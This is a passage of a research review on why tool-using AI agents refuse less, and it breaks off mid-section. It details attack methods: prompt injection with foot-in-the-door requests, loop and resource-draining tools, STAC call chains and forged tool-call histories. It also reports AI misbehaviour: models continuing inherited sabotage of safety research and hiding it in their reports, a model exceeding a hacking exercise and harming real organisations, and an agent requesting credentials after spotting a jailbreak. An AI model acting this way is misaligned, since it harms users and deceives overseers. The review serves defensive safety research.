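Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that accept both images and text. They gave the models tools that could do no harm themselves, for zooming in on a picture, labeling its contents, reading text in it or running code on it. The models then responded to harmful questions in prose. With tools, the share of requests they failed to refuse rose by 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

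Takehi and colleagues also varied the tools and the prompt format separately on five commercial models. Tools added about 4 points with either format, while the format added at most half a point. A fake zoom tool that always returned the original picture weakened refusal as much as a real one, so the effect didn't depend on getting useful new information. These results are good evidence that tool use weakens refusal even when the tools give the model no new way to do harm.

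*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a more dramatic figure. With a tool for transferring money, Llama 3.1 70B broke or tried to break a $1,000 limit in 85% of scenarios with ambiguous wording, though it never endorsed a violation in chat. This is weaker evidence about refusal than the paired studies provide, because a model without the tool can't make a forbidden transfer, and ignoring a payment limit isn't the same as complying with a malicious request.

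### Refusing in words after making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for runs in which a model refused in words but also made a forbidden call. They tested six commercial and open-weight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on requests for sensitive data in six regulated fields. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, they found 219 such runs, about 5% of the total, across all six models. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call.

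Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the final message, which the model wrote after all the calls had ended. Many of the cases in these figures are therefore delayed refusals, in which the model looked up the data and then declined to hand it over, rather than cases where it refused and acted at the same moment. Looking up the data is still a breach if the model should never have opened the records, but it is less serious than sending them to someone.

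The software also blocked forbidden calls in a third of the runs, so some of the "refusals" in those runs may only have been the model reporting the block. All the runs had tools, so the study doesn't directly compare tool use with chat.

An automatic keyword search of its records of Claude's reasoning found that, in 222 of 254 unsafe runs, Claude had identified the risk or the manipulation before going ahead. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak, resolved not to go along with it, and then requested four secret credentials, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary. The search was rough, but the pattern matches the finding that models can detect harm without refusing.

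### What forcing adds

None of the drops in refusals in this section required a forced call. AgentHarm allows a rough comparison between the effects of adding tools and forcing a call, though on different sets of tasks. For GPT-4o, moving from chat to tools lowered refusals by 22.7 points, and forcing the first call lowered them by a further 8.4. Forcing had the larger effect on Claude 3 Haiku, lowering refusals by 20.4 points, compared with 6.8 for tools. Forcing also delays refusals, which these figures don't show.

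Unlike a forced call, an instruction to use tools lets a model refuse before calling one. When Rodríguez and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b this instruction, it still refused 79.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 9.6% of the time, so forcing a call would have had few refusals to preempt. Attackers therefore gain the most from forcing calls on models that often refuse when only instructed to use tools.

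*Behavior Beyond Text* reports a high share of unsafe calls among those the models chose to make. That share can't be applied to forced calls, because a model that has to make a call could pick a harmless one.

### Before the first token

Both studies of internal mechanisms examined the model before it had written anything. Rodríguez and colleagues measured activations just before the first token of the reply, and Gupta and colleagues used what they call the decision token, which is apparently the same position. An account based purely on the order of the reply's tokens therefore can't explain the differences they found.

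But the state at that position determines the probabilities of the first token, and so whether the reply opens with a refusal or a call. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice on harmless coding requests. In Qwen3-8B, tool calls start with a special token, so the first token of the reply shows whether the model chose to call a tool. With the usual tool setup, that token's probability averaged 85% for neutrally worded requests. It fell to 0.4% when the requests were to discuss the code instead of writing it.

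Gong and colleagues conclude that the tool setup makes calling a tool the default for a task, and that the request can suppress this default. The instructions on how to format a call were enough to create the default. They note that this is structurally similar to refusal, but they didn't test harmful requests.

If harmful requests work the same way, tools could reduce refusals without weakening the model's recognition of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model in chat would refuse 97% of the time, and that a tool call has a relative weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 2. If showing the tools multiplies the weight of a call by 100, the chance of a refusal becomes

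$$\frac{97}{97 + 100 + 2} \approx 49\%$$

On this view, the push towards refusing is as strong as before, but there is now also a strong push towards calling a tool. A more harmful request would strengthen the push towards refusing, so the model could still refuse, which would look like the higher threshold that Rodríguez and colleagues found. Showing a model its tools would then be a mild version of forcing, because it makes a tool call more likely to come first, while forcing makes that certain.

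Order could matter again once the model has made its first call. Takehi and colleagues gave models tools and tested them on requests they had refused without tools. The models almost always refused when they made no calls, and they refused less often with each additional call. Earlier calls may have made the models more likely to answer, but the models also chose how many calls to make, and a model that is going to refuse has little reason to make any.

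A better test would keep the tools and change only what the model writes first. AgentHarm comes close with a prompt that asks the agent to reason and describe its planned calls before acting. Refusals rose from 48.9% to 61.7% for GPT-4o, from 85.2% to 93.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 1.1% to 10.6% for Mistral Large 2. But simply telling GPT-4o to think step by step before each response hardly changed its rate, which suggests that what a model writes before its first call matters, not just whether it writes anything.

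## Does an agent carry on once harmful actions are in its history?

A harmful action in an agent's history can make further harmful actions more likely, but the effect varies widely between tests. In the most careful test so far, four Claude models took over work that another model had begun to sabotage and actively continued the sabotage in 0% to 7% of cases. In an older test with weaker models, planting a harmless request alongside a malicious one raised the attack's average success rate from 42% to 76%.

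### How one call leads to the next

Each executed call and its result become context for the model's next decision, and this history can make the model more likely to carry on. Language models tend to continue the text they are given, and a transcript in which an assistant has completed three steps of a job usually continues with the fourth. Earlier results can also supply what later calls need, such as a victim's address to write to. The model may also take a call that went through without objection as evidence that such calls are allowed. But the history can also lead to a delayed refusal, because the purpose of a task sometimes becomes obvious only after several steps.

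A simple model shows how much depends on the chance of stopping. Suppose an agent has just made a harmful call. At each later step it stops with probability $q$, and otherwise it makes another harmful call. The chance of exactly $n$ further calls is $(1-q)^n q$, so the average number is

$$E[N] = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} n\,(1-q)^n q = \frac{1-q}{q}$$

The agent makes one further harmful call on average if $q$ is 0.5, nine if $q$ is 0.1, and nineteen if $q$ is 0.05. Some runs go on much longer than average. About 35% of runs include ten or more further calls when $q$ is 0.1, compared with about one in a thousand when $q$ is 0.5.

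An agent with a low, constant $q$ can do a great deal of damage, but its tenth harmful call makes the next one no more likely than its first did. A cascade, in the strict sense, requires $q$ to fall as harmful calls accumulate. Let $q_k$ be the chance that the agent stops after $k$ harmful calls. The average number of calls after the first is then

$$E[N] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1-q_k)$$

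As an invented and extreme example, let $q_1$ be 0.5 and let $q$ halve after every harmful call. About 29% of runs would then never stop by themselves. If $q$ stayed at 0.5, every run would eventually stop. Real runs also end when the task is finished or the software reaches a step limit.

### Why a falling stop rate may not be a cascade

A stop rate that falls with each further harmful call does not by itself show a cascade, because the rate can fall even if no agent's behaviour changes.

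Suppose half of all harmful tasks are so blatant that an agent stops with probability 0.9 at every step, and the other half are mild enough that it stops with probability 0.1. After the first harmful call, 50% of the runs stop. Most of the blatant tasks are then gone, so only 18% of the remaining runs stop after the second call and 11% after the third. The falling stop rate looks like a cascade, even though $q$ stayed the same within every run. This change in the mix of tasks could also explain Takehi and colleagues' finding that models refused less often with each additional tool call.

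A fair test would give one model the same task several times, with histories that differ only in how many harmful calls they contain. AgentHarm's forced runs come fairly close to this for a single call. In those runs, Claude 3 Opus eventually refused almost as often as it did when it could refuse immediately. But many of the forced first calls were probably innocuous searches, which would do little to make the model continue.

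### A harmless request alongside a harmful one

Agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a bigger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in ReAct agents, which write a short "thought" before each action and read an "observation" afterwards.

In the tests, the user made an ordinary request, and a tool result contained the attacker's instructions. The researchers used 510 attacks from an existing benchmark, each aimed at one harmful action, such as transferring money. Another language model made up the tool results. In the foot-in-the-door version, the planted text also contained a harmless, unrelated request, such as a simple calculation. An attack succeeded if the agent issued the harmful call with the right arguments. The researchers left out malformed replies.

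The table shows success rates. The last two columns are averages over eight different harmless tools, which the agent either had or didn't have:

| Model | Malicious request alone | With a harmless request, tool missing | With a harmless request, tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.3% | 29.0% | 54.1% |
| Mixtral | 30.3% | 37.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 | 57.5% | 54.2% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 91.6% |
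| Average | 41.9% | 47.0% | 76.4% |

The harmless request greatly increased the success rate when the agent could carry it out. When the tool needed for that request was missing, the average success rate rose by only about 5 points, and both Llama models became slightly less likely to obey. Nakash and colleagues emphasise a 15-point rise with missing tools, but that figure comes from the calculator, which they chose because its results were consistent across models.

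A further experiment suggests that adding a harmless request helps the attack only in small part because executing one call makes the agent more willing to execute another. Nakash and colleagues varied where the harmless request appeared in the planted text and whether the agent was to act on it before or after the malicious one. Placing it early in the text instead of late made a difference of 13.1 points, while having the agent act on it first made a difference of only 4.6 points. Even when the harmless action came second, the combined attack did better than the malicious request alone. A harmless request that the agent has a tool for may simply make the whole planted message look more like part of the job.

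The researchers' explanation is that a ReAct agent assesses safety mainly while it writes its thought, and seldom reconsiders once the thought mentions an action. To test this, they wrote the thought themselves. With only the malicious request present, a thought that planned to carry it out raised the rate at which GPT-4o mini obeyed from 9.3% to 95.4%. The two Llama models, which already obeyed most of the time, rose only to just under 80%. When the researchers added the calculator request, the average across the four models was 97.1%. Even a thought that mentioned only the calculation raised the average to 93.0%, from 81.8% when the agents wrote their own thoughts.

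A written thought of this kind is a prefill in the middle of a run, so an attacker who can only plant text in a web page can't use it directly. It does show how strongly one sentence in the agent's own voice can affect the next call. In terms of the stopping model, the study covers only the chance of a first harmful call, so it doesn't show what happens to $q$ after several.

### Taking over work that another model sabotaged

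A continuation evaluation places a model in a trajectory where harmful actions have already begun and records what it does next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed the most detailed one from an earlier set of tests.

In those tests, from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models acted as research assistants inside an AI company. The tasks involved monitoring or changing the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes the assistant's own model and sometimes a different one. A second model played the user and invented the tool results. The researchers looked for sabotage, such as deliberately poor work that would leave the model under study unchanged. After manual review, they found none in GPT-5 or three Claude models.

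Kirk, Souly and colleagues ran two tests in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), because a test on which every model scores zero doesn't distinguish between the models or show what they would do after a bad start. In the unprompted test, the model began each research task from scratch and had opportunities to sabotage it. In the continuation test, it took over a task that had already gone wrong. The models worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to finish whole tasks without human help. According to UK AISI's summary, there were 297 scenarios in all.

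To build the histories, the researchers had a separate model write trajectories in which the assistant's reasoning and actions showed an intent to sabotage the research, and refined these over several rounds to make them realistic. They cut the trajectories after the first act of sabotage, after about two-thirds of the acts, or at the end, then gave them to the tested model as its own record of the task so far. In some versions, they removed the earlier reasoning and left only the actions.

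| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | None found | 0% |

Three of the four models therefore did something after a bad start that the researchers never saw them do unprompted, but the rates are low. If we count each run in which the model actively continued as a failure to stop, Mythos Preview's $q$ just after the takeover was about 0.93. If $q$ stayed at that value, the model would take fewer than 0.1 further acts on average.

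We can't tell from these figures whether $q$ stayed there, because each combines histories with one act of sabotage and histories with many. Comparing histories cut early with those cut late would be close to the fair test for a cascade. But a longer record of sabotage gives a model both more to imitate and more chances to detect that something is wrong, which would complicate the comparison.

The researchers distinguished active continuation from disclosing and correcting the earlier problems. A model can also finish the task without doing any of these, leaving the damage in place. The 93% of cases in which Mythos Preview didn't actively continue therefore aren't necessarily cases in which it repaired anything. This matters most for the trajectories cut at the end, where the sabotage is already complete and succeeds if the model says nothing.

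Unlike in most of the attacks discussed so far, the user in this test wanted the research done properly, and the only pressure to sabotage it came from the history. The rates could well be higher with a malicious user who keeps asking for the next step.

### Hidden continuation

When Mythos Preview did continue, it often concealed this. UK AISI compared the models' private reasoning with what they told the user in cases where the history already contained reasoning about sabotage. Mythos Preview's reasoning and output disagreed in 65% of the cases where it continued. For example, it would reason about sabotage and then present the work as sound. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

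The institute doesn't know the cause. The model may have been partly copying the style of its history, since a saboteur's trajectory would presumably include some concealment, but the other models had the same kind of history and seldom concealed anything. The 65% figure applies to only a small fraction of the runs, so it may rest on few cases. The result still gives anyone who monitors agents a reason to check what an agent did rather than rely on its final report.

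Newer models are not always more resistant to prefills. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, but Anthropic reported that it was slightly more susceptible to prefills.

### Could the models tell that it was a test?

The main reason to read the low rates cautiously is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. When UK AISI asked them, all four models could reliably tell the evaluation scenarios from records of real use. Kirk and colleagues report that Opus 4.7, the only model that never continued the sabotage, also raised the possibility of a test unprompted notably often. This makes its 0% rate harder to interpret.

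In the earlier case study, Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulation and asked models to pick out the simulated record from a pair in which the other was real. The best model was right only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models found this easier with sabotage scenarios. The imitation of Claude Code was evidently convincing, but the subject of the sabotage tasks gave the test away. Better fake tools won't fix that, because an opportunity to sabotage safety research is suspicious however realistic the setting.

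Kirk and colleagues also tested only a limited number of scenarios. The institute acknowledges that models may rarely encounter such histories, but gives a realistic example in which an agent inherits a trajectory from a different model working on the same project. It says that models which continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in some untested situation, but that the relationship is unclear.

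### Does the model know that it didn't write the history?

In a continuation evaluation, the model being tested receives messages attributed to it that another model wrote. If the tested model notices, it might disown and correct the earlier actions, which would make it look safer than it would be after going wrong by itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone inserted or altered. Alexandra Souly and Robert Kirk worked on both that paper and the continuation evaluation.

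The experiments measured detection and resistance. Detection means the model, when asked, correctly identifies a message as foreign. Resistance means it moves away from the direction of the inserted text and back to its usual behaviour, whether or not it notices the insertion.

Harmful text is a poor way to study this, because a model that backs away from it may simply be refusing. Wang and colleagues used trivial preferences instead. From 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, they kept those that a given model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted an argument for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier reply.

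Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never called an unaltered message foreign. When the insertion was in its reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08 across all the models and conditions). An unfamiliar writing style mostly affected detection, while a clash with the model's preferences mostly affected resistance.

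A complete earlier reply is the closest of the three to a fabricated history. When one was inserted, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without detecting the insertion in 28% of cases, and detected it but went along with it in only 4%. A model can therefore stop following a bad history just because it conflicts with how the model normally behaves, without recognising that the history isn't its own. So low rates of continuation don't by themselves imply that the models recognised the history as fabricated.

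Results on harmful trajectories are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues had models respond to a history of serious misbehaviour, then asked them whether the earlier messages were their own. Opus 4.5 said no for 88% of the trajectories. But the researchers had no genuine examples of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly, so they couldn't check how often it would disown its own misconduct. Other results from the study suggest that it could do so. On ordinary software tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a trajectory as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed, and Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own trajectories even when they had succeeded.

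Some of the apparent awareness came from unintended formatting. In one experiment, the testing software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its answers, and removing them changed the results substantially.

Kirk and colleagues found low prefill awareness in all four models in their own evaluation. They didn't test Opus 4.5 and they used different trajectories, so their result doesn't contradict the 88%. Detection also depends heavily on how the model is asked. With the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) used an especially direct prompt, telling Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its reply and listing signs to look for. Models seldom mention tampering unless asked about it. When Wang and colleagues just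 asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the changes, and they did so rarely. A model may still have noticed changes that it didn't mention.

Continuation evaluations are a more reliable guide to attacks that use an invented conversation history than to forced tool calls or to cases where an agent was talked into its first harmful step. A developer who invents a history supplies text the model didn't write, as the test does, so an ability to spot such text would protect the model in both. After a forced tool call, the model has less reason to disown the arguments because it chose them itself. An agent that was talked into its first harmful step likewise has less reason to disown that step.

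### Histories that the models wrote themselves

Real incidents avoid the problem of foreign text, because the model produced the whole trajectory. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

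The model's account of what it was doing seems to have been part of the problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. This conclusion could keep a run going because it stays in the context and applies to every later attack as well as the first.

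One comparison supports this idea. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results that the model had received during an incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original session, the model recognised them as real in 1% of its actions, attributed them to the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest. Only the copies were asked to judge, which could explain some of the gap. The original session also contained the instructions for the exercise, so the model's earlier actions didn't necessarily cause the difference.

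A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain this behavior either. When Anthropic edited an incident transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still took offensive actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. They found similar results with models from other companies.

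## What does an attacker gain by repeating or chaining calls?

Repeated tool calls mostly cost the victim money and computing time. A chain of different calls can do more serious harm, because each step may look routine even when the steps together are destructive. An attacker who can write the conversation history can also invent a record of earlier calls that makes harmful text look like part of a legitimate job. These attacks need different kinds of access:

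| Pattern | What the attacker must control | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A call required on every turn | The settings of the API request | A loop and a postponed refusal |
| Text that makes the agent repeat itself | A user's message or text planted by a third party | Failed tasks and wasted resources |
| A tool that prolongs the task | A tool the agent uses, sometimes with a user's message | Wasted resources |
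| A chain of harmless-looking calls | A user's messages | Harmful actions |
| A false record of earlier calls | Tool definitions and conversation history sent through the API | Harmful text |

An attacker can waste an agent's resources without getting past a refusal. If an agent checks the status of a database 200 times, the task and each check are harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse. Chained calls and false records, by contrast, get a model to do something it should refuse.

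### Loops from forced calls

A setting that requires a tool call on every turn makes $q$ in the stopping model zero. Developers have run into the resulting loops by accident. In the forum thread *Infinite loop with "tool_choice": "required" or type*, a developer described a program that ran the model's calls and sent back the results until a reply contained no calls. It worked when the model could choose whether to call a tool, but when the developer required a call, the model kept returning the same calls. In another thread, *Tool_choice = auto sending content and tool_calls*, a user of Spring AI, a framework that runs the loop automatically, reported the same problem.

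Some frameworks limit repeated tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Agents*, a guide to its agent-building software, the software resets the tool choice to "auto" after a tool call to prevent infinite loops, but developers can turn the reset off. Microsoft's *FunctionInvokingChatClient.cs*, the source code of a similar component, describes a loop that runs until there are no more calls or it meets another stop condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

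Unlike a reset, a limit on rounds doesn't let the model refuse in prose while tool calls are still forced. OpenAI's software also lets developers end a run after the first tool call and use the tool's output as the answer. This prevents a loop too, but if the first call is forced, the model never gets to write a refusal.

Developers who force every call would usually be running up their own bills, so the main thing they gain is the postponed refusal.

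### Loops that ordinary input can trigger

An application can also loop because of a fault in its code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for such faults in source code without running it. The program scanned 6,549 repositories of agent software and flagged 74 possible faults. The researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. Those projects make up less than 1% of the repositories, but the program may have missed some faults, and the researchers left out cases in which an agent only fails to make progress.

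In one project, the code kept calling the model as long as its replies included requests for web searches. It added every reply and result to the history, with no limit on rounds or time, so only the model could end the loop. Many frameworks offer limits, but Hou and colleagues point out that developers may leave them out, set them badly or put them where they don't cover the loop. An attacker then needs only ordinary input, such as a document or a support ticket that leads the agent to keep retrying. The scan shows that a loop has no effective limit, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could keep the loop going.

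Long loops are expensive partly because the model reads its whole context again at each step. If the context starts at $c$ tokens and each call and its result add $d$ tokens, then $n$ steps require the model to read

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (c + i\,d) = nc + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d$$

tokens in total. With an invented $c$ of 2,000 and $d$ of 500, five steps take 15,000 tokens and 200 steps take 10.35 million. The agent makes 40 times as many calls, but the model reads 690 times as much text. Caching can make this rereading cheaper, but the total still grows faster than the number of calls.

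Repetition can do other damage if the tool changes something. An agent stuck in a loop may create the same ticket or write the same database entry hundreds of times.

### Telling an agent to repeat itself

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents fail by having them repeat useless actions. They ran 144 test cases in which a language model simulated the tools. Their most effective attack added an instruction to the user's request, telling the agent to repeat its previous action many times. This raised the share of failed tasks from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

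The attack was much weaker when it came from a third party. The researchers built two working agents, one for email and one for spreadsheets. Adding the looping instruction to the user's request made the email agent fail 90% of the time and the spreadsheet agent 85%. When the instruction was in an incoming email or in the spreadsheet itself, those rates fell to 20% and zero, respectively. It never worked when it was in the agent's memory. Emails that told the email agent to take some unrelated action succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 20% for those that told it to loop.

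These results come from very old models and measure failed tasks, not extra calls. They suggest that a crude instruction to loop works poorly for an attacker who can only plant text. Later attacks give the agent a plausible reason to continue.

### Tools that prolong the task

Many agents use tools that other companies run, often connecting to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside software. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if such a tool is malicious. Their tool kept its original name and eventually returned the correct result, but first it led the agent through several unnecessary stages, each requiring long filler text as an argument.

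The tests covered six open models in a simulator. Mistral Large had the largest increase in output, from an average of 87 tokens per request on one benchmark to 57,255 under attack, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase in any test was about 66 times. Energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560, and other jobs on the same machine ran at about half their normal speed. Most of the extra text came from the length of each call, because the attack was limited to about six calls.

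The user would often notice only the delay. Llama 3.3 70B completed 96.2% of one set of tasks under attack and 98.1% without it, although another model dropped from 95.4% to 76.3%. Two safety models that read the whole record flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, which is unsurprising because the record contained no harmful content. Limits on tokens or calls capped the cost, but the attack often still worked and used most of what the limit allowed.

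*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tool can prolong a task without returning false information. The attacker is a customer of an online service that charges a fixed subscription, so the provider pays for any extra model use. The customer submits a tool that accurately reports whether a background job, such as updating a staff directory, has finished. The customer then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the background job is complete before ending the task. If updates keep arriving, the job never finishes and the agent keeps checking.

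The attack needs the tool, the request and the continuing updates all at once. The table gives the median number of calls for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a limit of 40 turns:

| Setup | All calls | Calls to the added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Added tool, original request, continuing updates | 4 | 0 |
| No added tool, altered request | 7 | 0 |
| Both, no new updates | 5 | 1 |
| Both, ten updates and then no more | 37 | 33 |
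| Both, continuing updates | 40 | 36 |

With a limit of 200 turns, Qwen went from five calls to 200 on the same task, so some of the biggest increases depend on the limit the researchers set. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped after 26 calls on that benchmark, but on another, its requests to applications rose 94-fold, from 29 to about 2,700. On five business benchmarks, the average increase was about fourfold for Sonnet 5 and nineteenfold for Qwen. The agents still passed the checks for the original task in every run.

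Yu and colleagues ran 22 of their tools through five scanners meant to catch malicious ones, and none raised an alert. Each call ends normally and returns a true answer, so there is little for a scanner to detect. The agent's repeated checking is also reasonable up to a point, because the user asked it to wait for confirmation, but a sensible person would check a few times and then report that the job was still running.

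Both studies simulated the services involved. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that evidence from deployed systems is also limited for resource attacks that arrive through instructions in third-party add-ons.

### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, or STAC, uses several different calls to reach a harmful result. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compress an important document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive makes it redundant. The user finally asks the agent to free some disk space by deleting all ZIP files, which removes the only remaining copy of the document.

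Suppose a safety checker gives each call a risk score $f$ without looking at anything else. The total for this run is

$$f(\text{compress}) + f(\text{delete original}) + f(\text{delete ZIP files})$$

and it is the same whatever order the calls come in. But if the agent deletes the ZIP files first, then compresses the document and deletes the original, one copy survives. However good its scores are, the checker can't tell the safe order from the destructive one, because the harm depends on what is on the disk when each call runs. To catch it, a checker would have to read the whole trajectory or look at the state of the disk, for instance by testing whether a deletion would remove the last copy.

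Li and colleagues built 483 such cases automatically. For each case, GPT-4.1 planned a chain of two to six calls in which only the last would reveal the aim. It then ran each call in a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office workspace, and repaired any that failed. Another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote innocent-looking user messages to go with every call except the last. These messages, calls and results became the conversation history. Finally, GPT-4.1 played the user and had up to three messages to get the tested agent to make the last call.

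The attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one message and 91.2% after three, averaged over eight models. After three messages, the rate was above 90% for every model except Magistral Small (77.8%), which sometimes wasn't capable enough to finish the task. The agents explicitly refused less than 4% of the time.

These rates apply only to the final step, because the agents received the earlier steps as finished history. A real user would also have to get the agent to carry out those earlier steps. It usually would, because they are harmless, but some chains would fail before the last step. If an agent completed each of two preparatory steps 95% of the time, about 90% of chains would reach the last one. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged how innocent the messages looked, so there is no independent check on that judgment.

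The chain itself may matter less than the high success rates suggest. On 390 of the cases, a single request with the same final goal and no preparation succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full STAC attack, which also allowed more attempts. The agents refused only 0.5% of the single requests, so most of the failures among them must have had other causes. STAC gets past refusals because the agent seldom detects anything it should refuse. Preparation probably helped mainly by putting the environment into a state where the last call would work, and less by reducing refusals.

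Li and colleagues also tested defensive system prompts on GPT-4.1. The best one told the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. The table shows how often the attack had succeeded after each message:

| System prompt | First message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Summarise the user's intent | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
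| Weigh harms and benefits | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |

Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits raised its refusals after the first message from 1.9% to 29.8%, so it could recognise many of the chains when told to look for them. But the simulated attacker adapted, and most of the protection was gone after two more messages, so refusing once does little to stop an attacker who can reword the request and try again.

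### A false record of earlier calls

*Beyond the Prompt* describes an attack by someone who controls both the tool definitions and the conversation history. Under the definitions, the model must supply harmful text as a function's argument, supposedly as a sample for testing a content filter. If the model refuses, the attacker replaces the refusal in the history with an invented tool call and adds a false error report. The model then appears to have already accepted the task and made a mistake that it needs to correct. *Beyond the Prompt* calls the result a simulated moderation trace.

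One study tested an attack on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using up to nine queries per harmful request. A judge model scored the replies for harm, and a score of at least 60 out of 100 counted as a success. On average, the attack succeeded on 99.67% of requests from one benchmark and 98.33% from another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant, with attack success rates of 98% and 91%. Human raters agreed closely with the judge on a sample of the results.

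The false record was not the main reason for this success. The attack needed fewer than 1.5 queries on average, so it usually worked on the first one, before there was any refusal to replace. The researchers also removed parts of the attack and measured the average success rate again on the first benchmark, which has 50 requests:

| | With the false record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 99.67% | 92.00% |
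| Ordinary conversation | 70.00% | 42.00% |

Function calling added 50 points without the false record and about 30 with it. The false record added 28 points in ordinary conversation but only about 8 with function calling. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between models. Without function calling, the attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it worked every time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the false record was included.

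This is further evidence that the tool format weakens refusals even without forcing, since the models could decline to make a call and sometimes did. The researchers suggest a reason based on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model they could inspect. Its template places the attacker's tool definitions in the system message, beside the safety instructions, so the model may give both similar weight. The researchers didn't test this by moving the definitions elsewhere.

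The same experiments also tested an older attack, the jailbreak function from *The Dark Side of Function Calling*. It originally had an average success rate of over 90% on six models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded on 26% of requests from one benchmark and 5% from the other. The benchmarks and judges differ from the original ones, but the drop is large enough to suggest that newer safety training helped against this attack, though it helped much less against the moderation trace.

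An ordinary user can't carry out this attack through a chat window, or through an application that keeps its tool definitions on its own server. The functions also had no working code, so the attack produced harmful text but no actions. Getting an agent to act on a false record may be harder. When UK AISI gave Claude models invented histories of sabotage, the models seldom continued the sabotage, although they were working for a user who wanted the research done properly.

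The researchers also tested FCGuard, a protective system prompt that instructs the model to look for hidden harmful aims in the history, the tool definitions and the tool results. On the first benchmark, it cut the attack's success rate to zero on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 20% on Gemini 3 Flash. The other three models still produced harmful text for 84% to 92% of requests.

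## Can a model be taught to stop after a bad start?

Training can teach a model to break off a harmful reply that someone else has started. In one experiment, it cut the success rate of text prefills from about 50% to about 4%. It is much less clear whether this works for agents, because researchers have tested most of these training methods only on text. Of the main methods, only circuit breaking appears to have published results against forced tool calls.

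Some remedies let the model refuse partway through a reply, others make it judge the request before it acts, and one has it refuse by calling a tool.

### Training on harmful openings

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen a model's alignment by training it on examples that start badly and then recover. Each example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and learns to continue with the refusal, even if that means breaking off mid-sentence. The training minimises

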